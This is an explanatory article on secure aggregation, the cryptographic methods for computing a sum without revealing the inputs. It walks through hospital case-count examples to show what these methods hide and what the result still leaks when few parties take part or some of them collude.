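# What secure aggregation hides and what it leaks when few participants take part

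## How a sum is computed without showing the inputs

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute the sum of their private values without revealing those values to one another or to anyone else. Hospitals can use it to count the patients who have a rare disease without any hospital disclosing its own number, and a phone company can use it to improve a keyboard's word suggestions without collecting what people type. It is a special case of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a function of their private inputs and reveal only the agreed output. That branch of cryptography goes back to Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s.

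*SoK* (Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, 2023), a review of the cryptographic schemes, traces the name "secure aggregation" to about 2003, when engineers wanted to add up readings from wireless sensors without exposing any single reading. Smart electricity meters posed the same problem. More recent schemes serve machine learning, and the review counts around 37 of them.

A method that can only add can still be used to compute many other statistics. A mean is one sum divided by another. Once the hospitals know the mean, each can add up its own patients' squared distances from it, and a secure sum of those totals, divided by the number of patients, gives the variance. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to correlation coefficients and to the counts geneticists use to identify the rarer variant at a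 given position in the genome across all sites. Training a neural network on data held at different sites can also be reduced to computing sums.

### Federated computation and its two settings

In federated computation, data holders keep their data and exchange only values computed from it. When the goal is to train a model, this is called federated learning, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016. In each round of training, a central server sends the current model to the data holders, each holder adjusts it to its own records, and the server averages the adjusted models, giving more weight to holders with more records. The next round starts from the averaged model.

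Leaving the records where they are does not make them private. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) stresses that this basic form has no formal privacy guarantee, and that someone who knows the model and one user's update can sometimes infer an example from that user's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word. Such a model often has a parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and a phone's update changes that parameter only if the owner typed the word, so the update reveals which words the owner has recently used. The server needs only the total over many phones, which shows that somebody typed a word but not who.

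Avent and colleagues distinguish a cross-device and a cross-silo setting. In the cross-device setting, a million to ten billion phones or other small devices hold the data, and the server selects between 50 and 5,000 of them for each round. Bonawitz and colleagues envisioned selecting about 10,000 out of ten million. Phones can run out of battery or lose reception, so 5% or more of those selected are expected to drop out before the round ends. Each phone will probably take part only once in a training task.

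The cross-silo setting has between 2 and 100 data holders, typically hospitals, companies or other organisations. They have fixed identities, are almost always online, and can keep information from one round to the next. According to Malpetti and colleagues, all of them have to take part in every update, because there are few of them and each holds a large portion of the data. Nearly all applications in bioinformatics are cross-silo. A hospital in a group of three supplies a third of the terms in every sum, and the other two know who it is, whereas a phone's contribution is hidden among thousands of others that the server picks afresh each round.

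### Who takes part, and how they may misbehave

A participant is a data holder that contributes a value to the sum. A computing party is a machine that holds pieces of the protected values and carries out the protocol on them. It does not need data of its own. The coordinator is the server that collects the protected values and obtains the sum.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. *The FeatureCloud Platform for Federated Learning in Biomedicine* (Matschinske, Späth and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with exactly one coordinator and any number of participants, in which the coordinator may also be a participant. Other projects bring in outsiders. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* (Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues, 2024) describes a radiotherapy study in which university hospitals in Munich and Rome each supplied the records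 of 24 patients. The two hospitals were the participants, but there were three computing parties: one server for each hospital and a third at LMU Munich, which contributed no patient data and whose researcher could see only aggregate results. Each record was split across the three servers. Ballhausen and colleagues expect three such servers to be enough for any number of hospitals.

The protection in that study depends on the server operators not pooling their pieces. LMU Munich acted as the neutral party, but the Munich hospital belongs to the same university. A cryptographic proof cannot establish whether two such operators are independent, because that depends on how their institutions are related.

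Cryptographers distinguish two levels of misbehaviour. A semi-honest party (often called "honest-but-curious") follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. A malicious party departs from the protocol, for example by sending false values, altering the result or telling different participants different things. When the party is a server, these terms apply to whoever has full access to it, whether its administrator or an intruder.

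Collusion means that two or more participants, or participants and the coordinator, pool what they know. Colluding parties can still be semi-honest. In the model that Mansouri and colleagues call common, they share all their private information with each other but carry out every step as agreed. Semi-honest behaviour is safer to assume of hospitals that have signed a contract than of strangers. Malicious participants pose a separate problem, because nobody can see the individual values to check them. If a hospital enters 500 instead of 5, the total will be wrong, and the basic schemes do nothing to prevent this.

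### Additive secret sharing with three hospitals

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts, called shares, that add up to it. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 12, 7 and 5 cases of a disease and want to know the total. They agree to calculate modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any result.

Hospital A splits its 12 into three shares. It draws two numbers at random between 0 and 99, say 61 and 30, and chooses a third from the same range so that the sum of all three ends in 12. The third has to be 21, since 61 + 30 + 21 = 112. A keeps 61, sends 30 to B and sends 21 to C. B splits its 7 in the same way into 45, 80 and 82, which add up to 207. C splits its 5 into 90, 3 and 12, which add up to 105. B and C also keep one share each and send the other two to the other hospitals.

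| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (12 cases) | 61 | 30 | 21 |
| From B (7 cases) | 45 | 80 | 82 |
| From C (5 cases) | 90 | 3 | 12 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 96 | 13 | 15 |

Each hospital now adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. A announces 96, B 13 and C 15. These add up to 124, and the last two digits give the answer, 24, which is 12 + 7 + 5. The method works because the nine shares have the same sum whether one adds them by row, which gives back the case numbers, or by column, as the hospitals do.

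The shares that A sends out carry no information about its number. Suppose B and C compare the 30 and the 21 they received. If A kept a share of 61, it has 12 cases; if it kept 62, it has 13; and so on through all hundred possibilities. The two shares don't make any of these possibilities more likely than another, and no amount of computing power changes that. The totals that the hospitals then announce reveal only the sum and what follows from it.

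Wrapping around at 100 makes every possibility equally likely, but the sum is only correct if the modulus is larger than any sum that could occur. If the three hospitals had had 124 cases in total, the procedure would also have shown 24. Real systems therefore choose a modulus far larger than any sum they expect. *EasySMPC* (Wirth, Kussel and colleagues, 2022) uses 2^127 − 1, a number with 39 digits.

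EasySMPC is a desktop program that follows the same procedure as the three hospitals, with messages sent by e-mail. Every participant is also a computing party, and the computation takes two rounds of messages, one for the shares and one for the share totals. Each participant sends two messages to each of the others, so a group of 20 exchanges 760 messages, and the number grows with the square of the group's size. Wirth and colleagues summed 10,000 variables among 20 participants in less than five minutes, so the number of messages is tolerable at this scale.

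This form of sharing requires very little trust. Participants don't have to rely on an outside party, and the messages don't reveal a participant's number even if all the others collude, although the others can still draw conclusions from the sum. Each share must travel over a channel that only its addressee can read, because anyone who collects all the shares of a number can add them up to recover it. Every computing party must also finish. If C fails to announce its 15, A and B have no result.

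Threshold secret sharing relaxes the second condition. Adi Shamir's scheme, the best-known example, splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them can recover it, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. The secret can still be recovered when up to n − t parties are absent, but any t parties who collude can also reconstruct it.

Participants can also delegate the work, as Munich and Rome did, by sending their shares to a small number of servers. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a specification that was still a draft in August 2026, describes protocols for this arrangement. They keep individual values hidden as long as at least one of the aggregation servers is honest. The servers can also detect an invalid value, such as one from a faulty or malicious device, without seeing it.

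### Masks that cancel in pairs

Each share is as long as the value it protects. This hardly matters for a hospital's case numbers, but a phone whose model update has a million entries would have to send a million entries to every computing party. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each phone instead sends one protected update to a single coordinator.

Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. In the three-hospital example, A and B agree on 40, A and C on 25, and B and C on 70. A sends the coordinator 12 + 40 + 25 = 77. B sends 7 − 40 + 70 = 37. C sends 5 − 25 − 70 = −90, which is 10 modulo 100. The coordinator adds 77, 37 and 10 and gets 124, which is 24 modulo 100. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once.

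Exchanging masks the same length as the update would save no traffic, so each pair of users agrees only on a short secret, through a standard key-agreement procedure. Both users then expand it with the same generator into the same long string of random-looking numbers. For 16-bit values, Bonawitz and colleagues put a user's traffic at 1.73 times that of sending the bare update when 1,024 users take part and the update has about a million entries, and at 1.98 times with 16,384 users and nearly 17 million entries. Masks made this way lack the absolute security of truly random numbers and are only as secure as the key agreement and the generator.

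If C loses its connection after the hospitals have fixed their masks, the sum comes out wrong. The coordinator holds 77 and 37, which add up to 14 modulo 100, although A and B have 19 cases between them. The difference arises because the masks A and B share with C no longer cancel. To allow for dropouts, each participant splits the secrets that generate its masks beforehand with a threshold scheme and gives each of the others a share. When someone drops out, the coordinator collects enough shares from the rest to rebuild the missing masks and removes them from the total.

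This remedy alone is unsafe because C's message might merely be late. If it arrives after the coordinator has rebuilt C's masks, nothing protects C's value, even though nobody has cheated. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with a second mask, which each participant draws for itself and also deposits in shares. The coordinator may request shares of the pairwise masks for a participant who has dropped out, or shares of the individual mask for one who has stayed. An honest participant never releases both kinds for the same person, so one mask always remains on that person's value.

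The number of shares required for reconstruction should depend on how badly the coordinator might behave. Against a semi-honest coordinator, a threshold of just over half the participants is enough. If the coordinator can lie about who has dropped out, the threshold must rise to two thirds, and if it can also read some participants' memory, to four fifths. A higher threshold allows fewer dropouts because more participants have to finish. With the lowest threshold, the final sum may cover little more than half of those who began the round, which matters much more in a group of five hospitals than in one of five thousand phones.

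The participants also have to trust the coordinator early on, when they exchange keys. Phones cannot contact each other directly or independently check each other's identity, so the coordinator passes on all their keys, and a malicious coordinator could substitute its own. Bonawitz and colleagues openly accept this risk, arguing that the code for this step is small enough for outsiders to audit or for a trusted third party to run. Hospitals that already hold verified keys for one another don't have to trust the coordinator with this step.

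In the original protocol, every pair of participants shares a mask, so the work of setting up the masks grows with the square of the number of participants. A later version, SecAgg+, pairs each participant with only some of the others. This reduces the work, but fewer partners then have to collude with the coordinator to remove a participant's pairwise masks. Malpetti and colleagues chose SecAgg+ for their worked examples in bioinformatics, and the framework in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses the same partial pairing for recordings of brain activity.

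### One server for the values and another for the noise

*HyFed* (Nasirigerdeh, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, 2021) computes the sum without any communication between participants. Each participant adds a random number, called noise, to its value and sends the result to the coordinator. It sends the noise to another server, called the compensator. The compensator adds up the noise from all participants and passes on only the total, which the coordinator subtracts. If the three hospitals use 61, 45 and 90 as noise, the coordinator receives 73, 52 and 95, which add up to 20 modulo 100. The compensator reports a total of 96 modulo 100. The coordinator subtracts 96 from 20 and gets −76, which is 24 modulo 100.

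This is additive secret sharing with two shares per value and two computing parties. The noise cancels out of the result completely, whereas differential privacy deliberately leaves noise in the published figure. Participants do little computation and, as Malpetti and colleagues point out, need no connections among themselves. But if the two operators compare what they hold, they can read every participant's value, however many participants there are. Nasirigerdeh and colleagues therefore assume that nobody colludes, that everyone is semi-honest, that at least three participants take part and that all components run on separate machines.

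For non-negative whole numbers the noisy value reveals nothing, just as with the hospitals' shares. Negative and fractional numbers are a different case, since HyFed does not reduce them by a modulus and instead adds noise from a bell curve. The noisy value then says a little about the true one. Nasirigerdeh and colleagues give an upper limit for this, in bits:

I ≤ ½ log₂(1 + σ²_M / σ²_N)

Here σ²_M is the variance of the participant's values and σ²_N is the variance of the noise, 10^12 by default. The protection depends on the scale of the data. The limit is less than a trillionth of a bit for values with a variance of 1, but half a bit for values with a standard deviation of about a million. More noise would lower the limit but also reduce the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Another weakness is that the software draws its noise from an ordinary random-number generator, which Nasirigerdeh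 and colleagues chose for speed and acknowledge is not cryptographically secure. The zero-information result for whole numbers assumes truly random noise, so it does not fully apply to the program as they describe it.

### Adding numbers under encryption

Additively homomorphic encryption lets anyone combine encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum without decrypting them. A coordinator that receives encryptions of 12, 7 and 5 can produce an encryption of 24 without learning any of the four numbers. Paillier's scheme is a common choice. It supports only addition, so it requires much less computation than fully homomorphic encryption, which can compute any function.

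Someone must eventually decrypt the total, and the difficulty is deciding who should hold the key. A coordinator with the key could decrypt each hospital's number as easily as the sum. An outside party could hold the key and decrypt only sums, but the participants would have to trust it not to collude with the coordinator, and Avent and colleagues remark that federated learning does not normally have such a party available. Alternatively, the participants can divide the key among themselves, so that several of them must cooperate to decrypt anything.

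Mansouri and colleagues describe a variant in which each participant encrypts with its own key and the coordinator's key decrypts only the sum of all the values. In the basic version, a trusted dealer creates and distributes the keys once. Participants can then send many values, whereas pairwise masking needs fresh masks for every sum. Later work has removed the dealer, but the encrypted values are still large, and the coordinator still cannot decrypt the total if a single participant fails to reply. Both are smaller problems for a consortium of hospitals that are always online than for a population of phones.

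Special hardware can replace these protocols. Participants send their values over an encrypted connection to an enclave, an isolated part of a processor, where a program adds them and releases the sum. The processor also supplies evidence of which program is running. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), each participant does less work than in a multiparty protocol. Participants must instead trust the chip's maker and the enclave's isolation. Avent and colleagues consider it hard to rule out all leakage through side channels, such as running time or memory access patterns.

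## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Secret shares, masks and encrypted sums are all meant to replace a trusted third party. Suppose the three hospitals knew someone they trusted completely. Each would tell this person its number of cases, and the person would announce the total, 24, and reveal nothing else. A protocol is secure if no participant can learn more from it than they would have learned from the trusted person.

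### What a participant could have made up alone

Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, set out the formal definition for two parties. When the parties are semi-honest and the function involves no chance, as with a sum, it comes down to this:

S₁(1ⁿ, x, f(x, y)) ≈ view₁(n, x, y)

The first party holds x, the second holds y, and both learn the result f(x, y). The first party's view, view₁, is everything it sees: its own input, its random choices and every message it receives. The simulator S₁ is an efficient algorithm that gets x and the result but not y. The security parameter n, written 1ⁿ for technical reasons, sets the length of the cryptographic keys. The sign ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two sides apart, except with a probability that becomes negligible as n grows. The condition must hold for all x and y of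 equal length, and a matching one must hold for the second party. With more parties, the simulator gets the inputs of everyone the adversary controls.

If an algorithm without access to y can imitate the messages this well, the real messages cannot have helped the first party to learn about y. Take hospital A in the earlier example. A received shares of 45 from B and 90 from C, and later heard B announce 13 and C announce 15. The simulator is given A's 12 cases, the shares A drew for itself and the total of 24. It draws two incoming shares at random, say 8 and 52. Together with the 61 that A kept, they add up to 121, so A's announcement would be 21. The simulator then draws B's announcement at random, say 77, and sets C's to 26 so that 21 + 77 + 26 = 124, which ends in 24, the total. The invented numbers 8, 52, 77 and 26 were exactly as likely as the real ones, so once A knows the total,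 it could have written the whole record of the computation by itself.

*Combinatorial Privacy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a server that receives only two numbers, the sum of the participants' disguised values and the sum of their noise. The paper proves that a simulator can generate both numbers from the true total and some public settings.

Lindell and Pinkas recommend this strict definition over listing the bad things an adversary might do and ruling out each one. In their example, the first participant adds a random number to its value and passes the result on. Each of the others adds its own value, and the first then subtracts the random number to get the sum. No semi-honest participant acting alone learns more than the sum. But two who collude can work out the total of everyone between them in the chain, which nobody could derive from the overall sum, so the protocol fails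 the definition if participants can collude.

Against malicious parties, the definition compares the protocol directly with the trusted person. An adversary can still choose its own input and stop the computation early. The trusted person would have accepted a false case number, so a protocol that also accepts one is secure by this standard. If half or more of the parties may be corrupt, no general protocol can prevent a malicious party from obtaining the result and then stopping before the others get it.

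### The same guarantee in bits

Information theory offers another way to write the guarantee. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, put it as follows, here with C for the set of colluders:

I(y₁, …, y_N ; x₁, …, x_N | x₁ + … + x_N, z_C) = 0

Each of the N participants holds a value x_i and sends a protected message y_i, where i is the participant's number. The term z_C is everything held by the participants colluding with the coordinator, including their own values. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the messages reduces someone's uncertainty about the values. Everything after the vertical bar is what that person already knows. The equation means that someone who knows the sum and everything the colluders know learns exactly nothing more about the values from the messages, even with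 unlimited computing power.

Additive shares and truly random masks satisfy the equation exactly. Masks expanded from a short secret and Paillier encryption meet only the weaker simulator-based standard, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could undo both. Elkordy and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute the exact property to secure aggregation in general, including schemes based on homomorphic encryption.

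Recent theoretical work keeps the requirement of zero information and examines how many colluders a protocol can tolerate. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (2026) studies K users who all learn the sum, with K at least 3. In its three-user example, the first user learns the sum of the other two inputs and provably nothing else. Its main result allows each user to collude with up to K − 3 others, which leaves at least two users outside the collusion. *Optimal Rate Region for Multi-server Secure Aggregation with User Collusion* (2026) applies the same requirement to networks with three or more servers, each of which may collude with a limited number of users.

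### Inputs, outputs and side facts

In Elkordy and colleagues' equation, the sum appears after the conditioning bar, among the things the adversary already knows. Whatever the sum reveals therefore doesn't count as a leak, and the equation would still hold if the sum revealed every value. The equation describes input privacy, the protection of the values while the computation runs. Output leakage, meaning what the result reveals about an input, needs a separate measure. For federated learning, Elkordy and colleagues define this measure as the information that the averaged updates from all training rounds carry about one participant's data.

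Lindell and Pinkas also distinguish how to compute a function securely from whether anyone should compute it. If two people securely compute their average salary, each can work out the other's exact salary, even though the protocol worked correctly.

Engineers at Google distinguish data minimization from data anonymization. *Federated Select* (2022) explains that minimization concerns the system that runs the computation, while anonymization ensures that the final output does not itself reveal private information. Google's keyboard models show that a developer can replace the technology for one and still need the other. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an older system in which phones sent model updates under secure aggregation, combined with differential privacy, which limits one person's influence on the result by adding random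 noise. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data that only approved programs in hardware enclaves can decrypt. The enclaves now hide the inputs, but Google still relies on differential privacy to protect the output.

The coordinator can usually see some facts that are neither inputs nor outputs, such as who took part, who dropped out and how long the participants' lists of values are. Lindell and Pinkas restrict their definition to inputs of equal length, which the parties can achieve by padding the shorter ones. They also warn that running time can leak information. If two parties compare secret numbers digit by digit and stop at the first difference, the number of steps reveals how many leading digits agree. *Federated Select* discusses phones that download only the parts of a model they need. Which parts a phone requests may reveal something about its owner, and the strictest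 form of data minimization would hide that choice from the server.

A security proof can handle such side facts by declaring them public and giving them to the simulator. Lindell and Pinkas do this with the number of values each party holds in a protocol for computing a median. The proof is then correct, but anyone relying on it has to check which facts it declares public. In a study of a rare disease, for example, a hospital's participation may already suggest that it treats patients with the disease.

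### A hospital's total and a patient's record

Secure aggregation protects each participant's input to the sum. A hospital's input is usually a total over many patients, so the guarantee covers that total but not any individual patient.

Protecting patients does not necessarily protect the hospitals that hold their records. *Secondary use of patient data within decentralized studies* (Zoch, Gierschner et al., 2024) describes a set of German studies on rare diseases in which up to 17 university hospitals analysed their own records and sent tables of results to a data management centre. The analysis scripts replaced every count from 1 to 4 with "<5" to give patients some protection. The hospitals had little protection because the centre could still see each one's larger figures.

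The masking also made the results harder to interpret. If all 17 hospitals reported "<5" for some complication, the true total could be anything from 17 to 68. Zoch and colleagues suggest using secure sums instead, which would give the exact total without anyone seeing an individual hospital's count. They add that the output can still contain personal data.

Suppose a secure sum over all 17 hospitals showed one birth to a woman with cystic fibrosis in a certain month, and one such birth with complications. The coordinator could not tell which hospital she had been in, so each hospital's figure would stay hidden. But an acquaintance who knew about her illness and the date of the birth would learn that there had been complications.

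*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) treats the protection of institutions and the protection of donors separately. Its method looks for shared patterns in immune-cell data from several institutions, and secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution from the coordinator. The paper states that secure aggregation alone does not limit what the published pattern reveals about a donor. It therefore measures how well an attacker could distinguish donors whose data went into the result from donors whose data did not. The test covers both the merged pattern and the separate patterns that a coordinator would see without secure aggregation.

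### Counting what remains possible

If three hospitals, A, B and C, have 24 cases in total, an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell which of 325 possible combinations is the true one. If A had no cases, B could have any whole number from 0 to 24, which makes 25 possibilities, and C would have the rest. If A had one case, there would be 24 possibilities for B, and so on down to a single one if A had all 24. Adding these gives 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325.

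Hospital A knows that 12 of the cases are its own, so B and C have the other 12 between them. B can have any number from 0 to 12 and C has the rest, which leaves 13 combinations. The more cases a hospital has, the more it learns about the others from the same total.

| Who sees the total of 24 | Combinations left | If every hospital is sure to have at least 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 325 | 55 |
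| Hospital A (12 cases) | 13 | 3 |
| Hospital B (7 cases) | 18 | 8 |
| Hospital C (5 cases) | 20 | 10 |

The last column shows the effect of prior knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that only hospitals with at least five cases could join the study. A can then work out that B and C have 5 and 7, 6 and 6, or 7 and 5 cases. The protocol has released nothing new, but A now knows that each partner has between five and seven cases. An outsider who had read A's figure in an annual report could work out the same ranges.

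Counting combinations can also make the protection look better than it is, because some combinations are more likely than others. Even an outsider who considers all 325 equally likely can infer that hospital B probably has at most 12 cases, since that is true in 247 of them (76%). In practice, people know far more, including which hospital is the largest, which has a specialist clinic and roughly how common the disease is.

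In their formal definition of security, Lindell and Pinkas give the malicious adversary an additional input, z, which stands for anything it knows beforehand, and require the protocol to be secure for every possible z. The protocol's messages therefore add nothing to what the adversary can work out from z, its own input and the result. However, the definition does not limit what the adversary can learn by combining those three.

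### Permitting a bounded leak

The definitions so far do not allow the messages to carry any information beyond the sum. Chou, Kliewer and Yener (2026), in *Private Sum Computation*, ask what participants would gain by tolerating a little. In their model, each of L participants holds a random string of n bits and sends one message to a fusion center, their name for the coordinator. The fusion center must always obtain the correct sum of the strings. A protocol is (δ, T)-private if it also satisfies

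I(S₁, …, S_L ; X₁, …, X_L | Σ, S_C, K_C) / n ≤ δ

for every set C of at most T colluding participants. S₁ to S_L are the strings, X₁ to X_L the messages and Σ the sum. S_C and K_C are the colluders' own strings and the random bits they use as masks. The permitted leak, δ, is measured in bits per bit of string length. With δ = 0, the condition is the same as the one Elkordy and colleagues use.

Chou and colleagues limit T to at most L − 2. If all but one of the participants collude, they can subtract their own strings from the sum to obtain the last one. The messages then reveal nothing beyond the sum, so the formula gives a leak of zero even though the remaining participant has no protection.

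The participants draw their masks from a common supply of random bits. Chou and colleagues write the permitted leak as δ = α(L − 1), where α lies between 0 and 1. They prove, as their main result, that the supply must contain at least (1 − α)(L − 1) random bits per bit of string length. Allowing a larger leak therefore reduces the randomness needed, but each participant must still send at least n bits, whatever α is.

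With three participants, strings of 1,000 bits and α = 0.25, the messages may leak 500 bits. The common supply shrinks from 2,000 random bits to 1,500, while each participant still sends 1,000 bits. A simple way to achieve this is for each participant to send a quarter of their string unmasked and mask the rest. This exposes 750 bits, but 250 of them can be computed from the other 500 and the sum, so the leak is 500 bits. Chou and colleagues also show that the masks in any such optimal protocol must be shares of the common supply if the leak is symmetric across participants.

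Hospitals would gain little from this trade-off, since they can generate random bits easily. Chou and colleagues also considered networks with limited bandwidth, but their theorem shows that no bandwidth can be saved there. The limit also restricts only how much information is revealed, not which information. If each string recorded 1,000 test results, a hospital could publish 250 of them in full and still comply.

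The permitted leak is in addition to whatever the sum reveals. The sum's own leak is easy to overlook in this model because the strings are independent and equally likely, so the sum alone reveals nothing about any one participant's string. With case numbers, the sum can reveal something about each hospital. For example, a total of 24 rules out 25 cases at any of them.

### When "protects privacy" is a fair description

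Part of the disagreement over this phrase comes from the word "privacy", which Lindell and Pinkas use in two senses. In their list of requirements for a secure protocol, privacy means that no party learns more than its prescribed output. Secure aggregation protects this kind of privacy by definition. Later in the article, they use the word for the study of which functions are safe to compute at all, a field they call complementary to secure computation. A protocol for sums cannot guarantee privacy in this second sense, because it computes whatever sum the participants have agreed on.

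In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) criticise the widespread assumption that secure aggregation gives strong privacy against a semi-honest server in a single round of training. They find the protection weak because adding other participants' updates does not easily hide an update with many entries, and they call for further measures, such as adding noise.

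*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) views secure aggregation more favourably, even though it presents an attack on it. It considers secure aggregation strictly less confidential than differential privacy, but indispensable because it does not reduce accuracy and adds little computation. Most earlier attacks needed to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. This is compatible with the criticism by Ngo and colleagues, because a method can defeat most known attacks and still fall well short of strong privacy.

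Zoch and colleagues write in their introduction that merging only aggregated data makes it impossible to identify individuals, but they later warn, correctly, that even a secure sum can produce personal data.

The phrase is fair when it comes with a statement of whose data the method protects and what the result may still reveal. A consortium can safely promise that the coordinator will learn nothing about a hospital's case count beyond what the total implies. If it promises to protect patients' privacy, it needs a separate argument about what the total reveals, including to hospitals that already know some of the data.

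## Two participants, or only one honest one

Suppose hospitals A and B, with 12 and 7 cases, compute a secure sum without hospital C, and both learn that the total is 19. A subtracts its own 12 and learns that B has 7 cases. B learns A's count in the same way. Both followed the protocol, and neither needed to look at any messages. With C in the group, the same subtraction gave A only the combined count for B and C.

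A protocol that delivers the sum can't prevent this, because A already knows its own count and can subtract it. Even if a trusted person announced only the total, 19, to both hospitals, each could work out the other's count.

*Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally analyses a network without a coordinator, in which all users learn the sum. It requires at least three users, because with two "no meaningful security can be achieved". Each of two users can subtract their own value from the sum to get the other's, so the paper's zero-information condition would hold even if the two hospitals e-mailed each other their case numbers. Encryption therefore protects the numbers only from outsiders.

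Checking what A enters would not help B either. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, prove that the amount a participant can expect to learn from a sum does not depend on the number it enters, since it can always subtract that number from the result. A hospital with no cases could join, enter zero and read B's figure from the result.

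The two hospitals can, however, compute something other than a sum. Baccarini and colleagues call a function non-invertible if a participant cannot use its result to narrow another's input down to one or a few values. The average of two salaries does not meet this definition. Suppose A and B only want to know whether together they have the 15 cases they need for a trial. They can securely compute a yes or no answer. If the answer is yes, A learns only that B has at least 3 cases, and B only that A has at least 8.

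### When all the others collude

If all but one of a group's members pool their values and subtract them from the total, they learn the remaining member's value, so that member has no more protection than in a group of two.

Chang, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental realization of an entanglement access network and secure multi-party computation*, computed a secure sum for four parties using keys generated from entangled photons sent through about 20 kilometres of coiled optical fibre. The inputs stood for the fortunes of four millionaires: 55,406, 116,559, 988,150 and 2,839,885. In 30 runs with fresh keys, the numbers the parties announced looked random each time but always added up to 4,000,000. Quantum keys can expose an eavesdropper on the line, but, as Chang and colleagues point out, any three parties who know the total can still work out the fourth party's fortune. The first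 three have 1,160,115 between them, so they can subtract that from 4,000,000 to get the fourth's 2,839,885.

The four parties in this protocol form a ring, and each shares keys only with its two neighbours. Two colluders on opposite sides of the ring therefore hold all the keys that protect the other two parties, and can read both their fortunes. If every pair shared a key, two colluders would learn only the combined wealth of the other two. Three colluders could still find the fourth party's fortune by subtracting their own from the total, however many keys the parties shared.

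How much collusion a group can withstand also depends on who learns the sum. If all users learn it, the limit is K − 3 colluding partners, because each user already knows its own value. Zhang and colleagues put the limit at K − 2 for a coordinator, which has no value of its own. In a group of five hospitals, one hospital could thus collude with two others, or the coordinator with three, and the colluders would learn the total for the remaining two hospitals but not each one's value.

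Baccarini and colleagues call participants who are neither colluding nor the target "spectators", and conclude that their number matters most for protection. Their work builds on studies of the gender pay gap in the Boston area, which ran from 2015 to 2017 and used secure computation to combine salary data. The designers recommended at least five contributors. In a group of five, three spectators hide the target's value from one curious contributor. Two spectators remain if two contributors collude, and none remain if four do.

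A membership list does not show how many participants are independent. If nine of ten hospitals belong to one company, the tenth is effectively computing a two-party sum with that company. The company can work out the tenth hospital's number exactly, while the tenth hospital learns only the company's total.

Participants who drop out don't add to the protection either. In *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a network in which at least U users stay to the end and each may collude with up to T others. They measure communication rather than leakage, but the amount of data users must send in the second of two rounds also depends only on U − T − 1, the minimum number of survivors minus one user and its T colluders, and not on the number enrolled. With pairwise masks and a threshold of just over half, five hospitals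 may start a sum and only three finish it. If two of those three collude, they learn the third one's number.

### Giving the sum only to a third party

*Quantum Secure Multi-Party Summation with Graph State* (Lu and Ding, 2024) addresses the two-party problem by giving the sum only to a third party who contributed nothing to it. The two participants, Alice and Bob, encode their data in entangled quantum bits and send them to the third party, who learns the sum but neither value. Lu and Ding acknowledge that if the third party announced the sum, Alice and Bob could each subtract their own value to find the other's, so absolute security is impossible for a two-party sum. They propose forbidding the announcement in applications where the sum can be withheld.

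They give the example of a joint bid for a large project, with the client as the third party. Alice and Bob each want as much money as possible for their own part, but the joint price has to be competitive. The client compares it with rival bids. None of the three knows how the price is split between Alice and Bob until the client announces the outcome.

This protects Alice and Bob from each other only while the client keeps the price secret. If they win, they will presumably have to learn what the client will pay them, and each can then subtract their own part to find the other's. Even without the price, if Alice asked for 60 and hears that their joint bid undercut a rival's 100, she knows that Bob asked for less than 40. Collusion is also a danger from the start, since K − 2 is zero for two participants. If the client privately tells Alice the price, she can work out Bob's part.

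The example also doesn't quite fit the protocol, which adds binary digits without carrying. It would add 5 (101 in binary) and 3 (011) to get 6 (110) instead of 8. To compute a price, the protocol would need a way to carry digits. The subtraction problem is the same for both kinds of sum.

Withholding the sum can work when only the third party needs it. A health authority might use two hospitals' combined demand for a medicine to decide how much to keep in stock, without ever publishing the figure. But medical researchers usually want to publish their results, and the hospitals that supplied the data can read them.

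### The Munich–Rome study

Ballhausen and colleagues believe their radiotherapy study was the first international clinical study to use secure multiparty computation. The patients had metastases in an adrenal gland. Surgeons often remove such tumours, so few hospitals treat many of them with radiation. The 24 records from each hospital contained 44 items of data per patient, including sex, age and radiation dose.

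The team first ran a computation on both hospitals' records on 25 January 2024, 14 months after proposing the study as a test case. The preparations included agreeing on data formats, setting up the servers and writing 98 pages of documentation for the data protection officers. Ballhausen and colleagues note that most of the steps would have been necessary for ordinary data sharing too. Computing a mean over both hospitals took 0.82 seconds, and a median took 0.85 seconds. Median survival was 19 months, and the treated tumours shrank or disappeared in 48% of patients.

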